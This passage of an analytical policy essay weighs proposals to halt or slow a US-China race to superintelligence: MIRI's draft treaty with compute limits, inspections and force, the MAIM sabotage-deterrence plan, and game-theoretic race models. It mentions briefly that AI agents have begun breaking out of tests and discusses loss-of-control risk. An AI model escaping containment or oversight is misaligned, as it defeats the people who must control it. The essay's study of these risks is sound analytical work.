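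| Train with no more than a fixed amount of compute | It shrinks if the limit is low enough to cancel the American advantage in chips | The United States |

A fixed ceiling best answers the complaint that restraint would freeze the leader's advantage, because China could catch up before both countries stopped. Xie told *Newsweek* that the two countries should be catching up with one another and "need to jointly install guardrails and brakes". The word "brakes" suggests that he does not object in principle to slowing down, but he did not say on what terms.

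Chinese scholars expect less. In May, Concordia AI quoted a Tsinghua scholar who called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended narrow work on shared dangers, such as joint exercises and methods for testing models. She also warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Beijing objects to American terms, but the scholars at Tsinghua CISS criticise China for not publicly setting out clear aims for the dialogue, which has let the United States shape much of the agenda.

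McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and proposes combining a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. More pressure might make China more willing to bargain, but it would also strengthen the Chinese argument that safety talks are another way to hold the country back. Beijing has also become less interested in relief from the controls, which suggests that it has learned to live with them.

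Washington could test the Chinese position by proposing a fixed limit on one capability, such as automated AI research, and agreeing to discuss chips as part of the same deal. Beijing would then have to accept an equal limit, reject it openly or say what else it wanted. An American government determined to stay ahead has a reason not to make this offer, because China might accept it and the United States would then be bound by the same limit.

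## The view that building must be halted, by treaty or by threat

The most detailed published plan for a limit that applies equally to all countries is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop everyone, including themselves, from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Other writers expect rivals to restrain each other without a treaty, because each would be ready to sabotage any AI project that threatened it.

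Both plans assume that a country cannot make itself safe by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, estimate that if America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They do not think researchers will learn to control superintelligence before companies build it, but they say a government need not be that pessimistic to agree with them. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks in industries such as nuclear power.

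### What the draft treaty would limit

The draft measures the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It sets four rules:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it first, and only with techniques on an approved list |
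| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ceiling is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computing power as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

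Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a group small enough to escape the rule would be little use for a banned training run.

A limit on computation would soon become ineffective if research continued, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. The amount needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce as good a model as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does today. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper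 to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods that use many scattered groups of chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could secretly develop a new approach to AI.

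The draft may also be partly out of date. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do a large share of that research, a treaty must also control how people use it, which would require more intrusive inspections. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, a treaty signed now would probably need much closer monitoring of what existing models are doing than the draft requires.

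### Who would run it and how it would end

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. A technical body under the Council would organise inspections and update the rules. Its director could change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

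This arrangement answers some of Beijing's complaints, because China would have as much say over the rules as the United States and would face the same fixed ceiling. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They also warn that inspections could leak secrets, that the AI industry would lose money and that governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and data centres.

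Any member of the coalition could request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours, but only after the whole Council had approved. Under the draft treaty, a Council member accused of cheating keeps its vote, so China could block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one in America. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and, if they found something alarming, on sanctions or force. The treaty therefore depends partly, between the two countries that matter most, on the same threat of attack as the plan without a treaty.

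The treaty would have no end date, but its members would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to do the building. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they would not count on it being long enough.

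A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice, and Scher and colleagues say their conditions go further than any they readily found in past treaties. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to disarm first, so the disarmament requirement would mostly give the remaining members a legal reason to act against it.

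### What happens to states that stay out

A country that refuses to join the treaty could undermine it without building superintelligence itself. In a separate essay, MIRI points out that it could take in researchers who wanted to continue banned work, or host secret projects for governments that had signed. Its companies could also sell AI services more cheaply because they would not have to pay for safety checks and monitoring. Watching all these countries would be expensive, especially for small members in the early years.

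To encourage countries to join, MIRI would let members use the coalition's monitored computing centres, and richer members would give poorer ones technical advice and help with costs. Countries outside the coalition would get no AI chips or chipmaking machines, and members could ban imports of AI services from them. People who moved abroad to continue banned research would risk arrest.

Withholding chips is the most promising of these measures. If the United States, China and their close allies all took part, MIRI thinks nobody else could produce the most advanced AI hardware. An outsider's existing chips would wear out and become obsolete, but that would take years, so the measure would work much better against a country that had not yet stockpiled chips.

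MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to treat a defiant country. North Korea is a discouraging example because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Efforts to limit nuclear weapons have continued after several such failures, but by MIRI's own reasoning, even one failure might end a ban on superintelligence.

The draft therefore allows force. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member must try sanctions and similar pressure first. It must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each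 action afterwards.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the treaty as a way to avoid war, because a state that understood the danger might otherwise attack any country it believed was building superintelligence. Inspections and a process for settling disputes could well prevent some attacks between members. But the most likely target is a country outside the treaty, which has not promised to accept an attack without fighting back.

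### Coalitions that leave out the main rivals

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Yet neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to lead a ban. Middle powers, which are too small to win an AI race but could have considerable influence together, might start without them.

One design for such a coalition would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of world economic output and 20% of world population. Until then, members would not have to confront a superpower. Afterwards they would restrict exports of AI hardware and software, and imports of AI services from non-members. If a country continued dangerous research, they would move together from targeted sanctions to a broad embargo and then to economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right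 of self-defence. The hope is that one superpower would eventually join, leaving the other so isolated that it would have to follow.

Some middle powers have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and two of the three main suppliers of the memory used in AI chips are Korean. But the United States could press each member of a coalition separately, with threats over trade or defence, until some of them left. Pressure from the coalition could also come too late, since a government that believed superintelligence was close might accept enormous economic losses to get it.

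Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) takes a more modest view of what middle powers can do. It advises them to gain enough choice and bargaining power to avoid becoming subordinate to American or Chinese AI while keeping the partnerships they value, which is far short of an embargo. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* nevertheless argues that it is now up to middle powers to build safety rules, because the superpowers have chosen to pursue their own interests.

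In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed another partial coalition, in which democracies would coordinate their AI rules, share chips with trusted partners and restrict access for adversaries. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes Amodei's call for governments to be able to block dangerous models but thinks the coalition is too narrow. Inspectors need to go where the dangers are, including countries that democracies do not trust. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they have helped to write. An engineered disease or a system out of control could harm countries that had no part in the coalition.

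Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on how to check frontier AI, with the countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks playing a central role in setting standards. A body with support well beyond one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

The objection about inspections is the more serious for a halt, because a coalition without China could not inspect the largest programme outside the United States. The objection about legitimacy also applies to MIRI's treaty, whose two-member Council would make rules for everyone. A broader body would be fairer but would probably take much longer to set up.

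### The plan to deter by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described how rivals might restrain each other without first agreeing on a treaty. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

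Katzke and Futerman see the danger of a first strike as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would use it as a deterrent. If a state seemed about to become unbeatable, its rivals might begin by secretly disrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to seek dominance.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival had finished building. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could agree on limits they could check. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that governments may end up in something like this situation by default.

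For the threat to work, a state must notice a dangerous project in time and make clear what would provoke an attack. It must also be able to do enough damage, and both sides must be able to stop fighting afterwards. Critics have found problems with each condition.

### Noticing in time

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states would watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to see, but a better algorithm can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had trained it so cheaply. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack.

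Spying would make up for some of this, but Arnold expects it to cause new problems. An agent who can see how far a laboratory has got can probably also steal its methods. The United States would also learn less than China, because Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. That answer is reasonable if a state only has to find the data centre, but less reassuring if its spies must also find out what the chips inside are doing.

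### Drawing the line

The clearest trigger MAIM's supporters have proposed is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is very late to intervene. A laboratory could also approach that point by handing a little more of its research to AI each month, with no single step seeming to justify an attack.

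Events since then support the second point. American companies have handed more and more of their research to AI, and no government is known to have treated this as a reason for sabotage. Perhaps the companies have not reached the red line, since people still take part in the research. But a foreign government would find it hard to tell when they had.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect, because a government knows at once when its grid has failed but might never learn that a foreign laboratory had stopped using human researchers.

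MIRI would draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Governments could watch for these activities more easily, but they would have to delay many useful kinds of AI. Drawing the line there would make MAIM resemble the draft treaty.

### Doing enough damage

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to an earlier version if someone corrupts it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. In war games described by MIRI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept building more slowly. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford is also sceptical.

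Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. It might as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

A little algebra shows what the threat needs. Let V be what a state expects to gain from superintelligence, q the chance that an attack stops the project, and C whatever the state loses in a successful attack besides the project itself. Compared with stopping voluntarily, carrying on is worth (1 − q)V − qC. The threat deters only if

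C > V(1 − q)/q.

If C is zero, the threat fails unless the attack is certain to succeed. If the attack has a 90% chance of success, C must be more than a ninth of V for the threat to work. If the chance is 50%, C must be more than V.

In reality C is not zero, because a state that stops can still use its data centres to serve customers, and bombing would destroy them. But if V is lasting dominance over every rival, the loss of some data centres is far smaller. The attacker would have to threaten more, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI, which MIRI warns would be much more likely to start a wider war. A government that takes the danger of losing control seriously, however, should expect less from superintelligence, which makes V smaller and deterrence easier.

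Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else of its intentions. They add that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that the chip supply is fragile enough for powerful states to interrupt it for months or years.

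### Keeping the fighting limited

Each side might attack early because it expected the other to. Arnold describes a state that strikes first because it thinks its rival is about to strike its data centres. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM therefore has no stable equilibrium, meaning that at least one side could always do better by changing its behaviour.

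*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that leaders on both sides must already believe in MAIM for it to work. A government that thought of AI as an ordinary industry would see a missile strike on a data centre as an unprovoked attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also propose that rivals discuss in advance how their responses might escalate, so that an early act of sabotage would be understood as a warning.

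Supporters of MAIM are right that a race would be dangerous without it, and *Against racing to AGI* agrees that racing makes escalation more likely. This is a good argument for choosing MAIM over a secret race in which nobody has discussed what would lead to war, but a weaker argument against an agreement that reduces the reasons for attacking.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, suggests mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also of RAND, emphasise resilience too in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and want to discourage conflict without disrupting American progress. Their approach conflicts with MAIM, which works only while data centres remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to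 protect data centres so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

### A third state that refuses inspection

Suppose a country other than the United States and China announces that it will train a frontier model on 10,000 H100s and will not admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size. At the chip speed they give, the training run would pass the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in a little over a day and reach a hundred times that limit in about four months.

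Under the treaty, the coalition should have refused years earlier to sell the country chips. If the country had obtained them anyway, the coalition would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. Members could offer it access to their own computing centres if it joined, and threaten it with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans if it did not. If this failed, or there was no time to try it, any member could sabotage the data centre, seize the chips or bomb the site.

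The coalition's members would make much of their sacrifice long before the crisis, by giving up their own frontier training. Sanctions would then hurt their exporters as well as people in the target country. The most likely failure is that sanctions would take longer to work than the four months the training needs. MIRI also warns that members with large stocks of chips might abandon the treaty and join the race if they doubted that anyone could stop the project.

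Under MAIM, the announcement would not by itself cross the red line. The United States and China would each have to judge how close the country was to fully automated AI research. Since 10,000 chips is a small number by their standards, they might just watch. If they became worried, they would demand to see more and treat a refusal as a sign of hostile intent. They could then secretly sabotage the training, openly launch cyberattacks on it and finally bomb the data centre.

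The United States and China would keep their own AI programmes, so in the years before a crisis they would give up much less than under the treaty. Most of the burden would fall on the third country and on people living near its data centres, although whoever attacked would risk retaliation. That inequality is also a weakness. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that each side must be able to see and sabotage the other's projects for the threat to be stable. A small country probably could not do this to a superpower, so it would have good reason to look for a protector. If China protected it and the United States attacked, the two superpowers could go to war.

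MAIM could also fail if nobody took the project seriously. A country far behind the leaders is unlikely to dominate them, but it could still lose control of a system capable of great harm. The treaty is better suited to this danger, since its limits do not depend on who is ahead. It would also make a war between the superpowers less likely, because both would have promised not to retaliate for a justified strike.

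Neither plan seems likely to stop a country that has nuclear weapons. The military strikes that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents were against Iraq and Iran, which had none. When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the Security Council responded with sanctions.

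## Whether the rivals want a race: what the models of races show

Every plan discussed so far depends on a guess about what Washington or Beijing would do if the other stopped. A government that would stop too mainly needs reassurance that its rival will stop, while one that would carry on and try to win needs different incentives, such as a penalty for building or a payment for stopping. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a precise way to describe this difference.

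### Two games that look alike

Suppose two countries each choose between holding back and building. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both build, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. The tables show one country's payoffs. They differ only in what it gets for building alone, which is 5 in the first table:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Build** | 5 | 2 |

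In the second table, building alone pays 3:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Build** | 3 | 2 |

The first set of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. Building is better whatever the rival does, since a country gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival builds. Both countries therefore build and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back.

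With the second set, a country does best by copying its rival. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls this game the stag hunt, after Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. The trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe has the same structure.

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 4p on average, and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better if

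4p > p + 2, which means p > 2/3.

With Katzke and Futerman's scores, a country needs only 11% confidence that its rival will hold back to choose restraint itself, because mutual restraint is five times as good as racing alone. Here mutual restraint is only a third better, so the country needs much more confidence.

Fear of losing control can change a country's payoffs from those in the first table to those in the second. If building alone pays 5 when the AI stays under control and 0 when it does not, a chance r of losing control makes building alone worth 5(1 − r). That value falls to 4 when r is 20% and to 3 when r is 40%. If officials score a loss of control at −20 instead of 0, it reaches those values at 4% and 8%. So two governments can agree on the odds of a disaster and still be playing different games, because one thinks the disaster would be much worse. *Superintelligence and the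 Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of extinction depends on who builds superintelligence. A country puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too. If the rival is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. Suppose the country values a world it dominates at 1, a shared world at m and extinction at 0. When the rival is going slowly, going slowly is worth 0.9m and rushing 0.5, so the country should go slowly unless it thinks a shared world is less than about 56% as good as one it dominates.

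Other models reach the prisoner's dilemma by leaving this danger out. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Pausing always lowers that score if the rival continues, but the score includes no penalty for losing control of AI. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while misaligned AI is a future one. That is harder to accept now that AI agents have started breaking out of tests.

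Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put both games in one model. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that pauses has none. Let C be how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good a safe victory is. For evenly matched enemies, in a race where second place is worth nothing and the stronger side usually wins, their formulas give three results:

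- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

A country that is ahead will join a mutual pause at lower values of C than its rival will, because it has less need to gamble. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both make the same choice, it prefers to join a mutual pause once C passes 0.4, but the follower does so only above 2.8. With a larger lead, the leader pauses and the follower races at some values of C.

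*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a greater shared catastrophe widens the range of cases in which rational players deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. If a country's rival will deploy anyway, a worse catastrophe does not make holding back more attractive, because the country faces it either way. Fear of losing control therefore favours restraint only if a country believes its own restraint would reduce the danger.

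### When a country can afford to be wrong

Jervis thinks fear of being exploited drives countries apart more than anything else does. A country that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but a vulnerable one has to act on suspicion. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Both sides wanted to be safe, but they disagreed about the payoff for falling behind, which the tables set at 0.

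Jervis argues that restraint is safer when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, because a country can then protect itself without alarming its neighbours. It is also safer when defending is easier than attacking, because a country can then fall somewhat behind and still be safe. The situation is worst when attacking is easier and offensive preparations look the same as defensive ones.

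AI mostly fails the first condition. A model that finds flaws in American software so engineers can repair them can also find flaws in Chinese software. Some precautions are clearly defensive, though, such as fixing hospital computers, keeping manual controls for the power grid and protecting the systems that command nuclear weapons.

Whether defence has the advantage probably depends on how capable AI becomes. In hacking, getting a new model first helps a defender only if people install the fixes it makes possible, and an attacker may need just one computer that nobody has updated. Between nuclear powers, the threat of retaliation still protects a country that is several months behind in AI, but it would not if AI could disable that country's nuclear forces.

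Restraint is therefore likely to be safer now than later. Governments could extend this period by making their computer systems and nuclear forces harder to disable, which would reduce the harm if a rival cheated. But Jervis warns that a country that becomes safe by growing much stronger than everyone else gives its neighbours more to fear. A government that is content today also cannot bind its successors, so a rival has to consider what the next leader might want.

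### How racing teams trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how careful teams will be when they compete to build the first powerful AI and none of them stops. Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

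A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The trade-off is easiest to see if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose n teams all choose safety level s, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth se, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

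s = μ/(en), or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely, because a team with many competitors is unlikely to win and so has less to lose by being careless. The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
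| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting corners would help. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. When the two are close, this leaves hardly any room for safety. Amodei's rule for slowing down follows much the same reasoning.

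There are exceptions. When enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. More teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. But the general result that more teams increase the danger has some recent support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

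### What changes when luck and replies matter

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. When a small advantage is unlikely to decide the race, countries gain little by cutting corners and are more careful. Countries compete less if they learn they are far apart, and harder if they learn they are close. Overall, public knowledge of each country's position is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small advantages are very likely to decide the race.

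The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race, by contrast, began because of openness. The Soviet Union's public success with Sputnik, also in 1957, showed the two rivals how close they were. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

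Frontier AI has both problems. Public rankings show that the United States and China are close, and each can worry about models the other has not released.

The country that is behind in a race may be the more dangerous one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, while a capable and very hostile follower is willing to take the risk sooner. They also find that making the technology safer can tempt countries to use it earlier, which cancels some or all of the benefit. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. This result is consistent with the theory,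 though players in an experiment are a poor substitute for governments. On this evidence, a policy of keeping China a few months behind could make it more likely to cut corners on safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that can respond to each other. Each can change its speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a constant rate g. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, it may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

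Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on the risk of racing, which they express as a constant rate of disaster:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed regardless is no longer stable.

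If g is ½, α is 2 and β is 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with a risk of 0.9 in which a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, then speeds up again once the rival has caught up. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. A failed attempt at restraint therefore need not be ruinous, though the loss could be much larger with other numbers.

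In this model, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then both advance no faster than safety research. This form of restraint would be unwelcome in Washington because the leader gives up its lead. Amodei, by contrast, wants the United States to slow down but stay ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge increases danger, but in their model, teams choose once and cannot react, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take more risks. When competitors can react, the same information lets each hold back for as long as the other does. Openness is therefore most useful alongside an agreement, or at least an understanding about how each side will respond, and it could do harm without one.

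### Why an appeal changes little, and what changes more

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why the heads of the leading AI companies, several of whom say AI is a huge danger, cannot simply agree to pause and then approach China's leader. They might manage to agree on a pause, since they can talk to each other and would keep most of their business. But the tables show why talk alone would do little between states.

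In a prisoner's dilemma, an appeal for restraint doesn't change the payoffs, so building is still the best choice. In a stag hunt, an appeal could work if the rival believed that the country making it would hold back too, but the rival has little reason to believe this. A country that intends to build gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival also builds, so it gains by promising restraint, just as a country that means to keep the promise does.

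A costly signal is an action that makes a promise more believable because a country that meant to break the promise would be unlikely to take that action. The action has to be a greater loss for a dishonest country than for an honest one, because the dishonest country gains more from being believed. A country with stag-hunt payoffs gains 2, because both sides then hold back and it gets 4 instead of 2. A country with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs gains 3, because it can build while its rival holds back, so it would accept a larger loss to send the same signal. Examples of good signals are admitting inspectors and moving chips from research to serving customers in a way that takes months to reverse.

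Side payments can change the game. In the first table, a penalty of more than 1 for building alone would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a penalty of more than 2 for building in any circumstances would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. A reward for holding back would work the same way. But a leader may stop paying once its rival is too far behind to threaten it. Stafford and Trager suggest in *The IAEA Solution* (2022) that the leader instead share some of its discoveries in return for the follower giving up the dangerous technology. The follower can return to the race if the leader stops sharing. When winning is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

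Nobody knows whether a gap of three to seven months falls in that range. The idea is also awkward for Washington because its export controls have the opposite aim. But it would give Beijing something in return for restraint, which the American proposals of 2026 did not.

Repeated dealing helps even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries hold back, and each will build for good if it catches the other building. A country that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. If the chance of another round is d, holding back is better when

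4/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + 2d/(1 − d), which means d ≥ 1/3.

So each country has a reason to hold back if the chance that the game will continue is at least one in three. But if both knew which round would be the last, neither would have a reason to hold back in that round, and so neither would have one in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game played in rounds, which the arrival of AGI could end at any time. Restraint is easier to sustain in this model when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the current round and when going slowly brings large benefits in the meantime. This is a strong reason to start negotiating early, because the threat of a worse relationship later becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI gets closer. Income from existing AI can also help, because a country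 earning well from it has more to lose by breaking an agreement. All of this requires each side to find out fairly quickly when the other has cheated.

One government could announce a small, visible slowdown and promise to extend it if the other matched it, but return to full speed if the other did not. If the race is a stag hunt, a rival that saw the first country hold back would prefer to do the same, because its payoff would be 4 rather than 3. The first country would risk only a short delay. Very small slowdowns would reveal little about the rival's intentions, since a country planning to cheat could match them without giving up much. Each round would therefore have to require a slightly larger sacrifice than the last.

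### How to tell which game it is

American and Chinese officials' statements about each other's intentions fit several explanations. Carlsmith notes that a government that does not believe in the danger may be in neither game. It would build AI regardless of what its rival did, and would not want a treaty that stopped both. Trump's remark that AI's dangers would not happen fits this case better than it fits a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty might still change such a government's behaviour.

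The two countries may also have different payoffs. If one has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and the other those of a stag hunt, the first will build, and the second, expecting this, will build too. Information about the less willing government is therefore the most useful for predicting whether an agreement would hold.

Roussel and colleagues see signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite expert statements, the Bletchley summit, the creation of AI safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. This is reasonable evidence about experts and the American public, but weak evidence about either government's leaders, because both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration and kept building AI.

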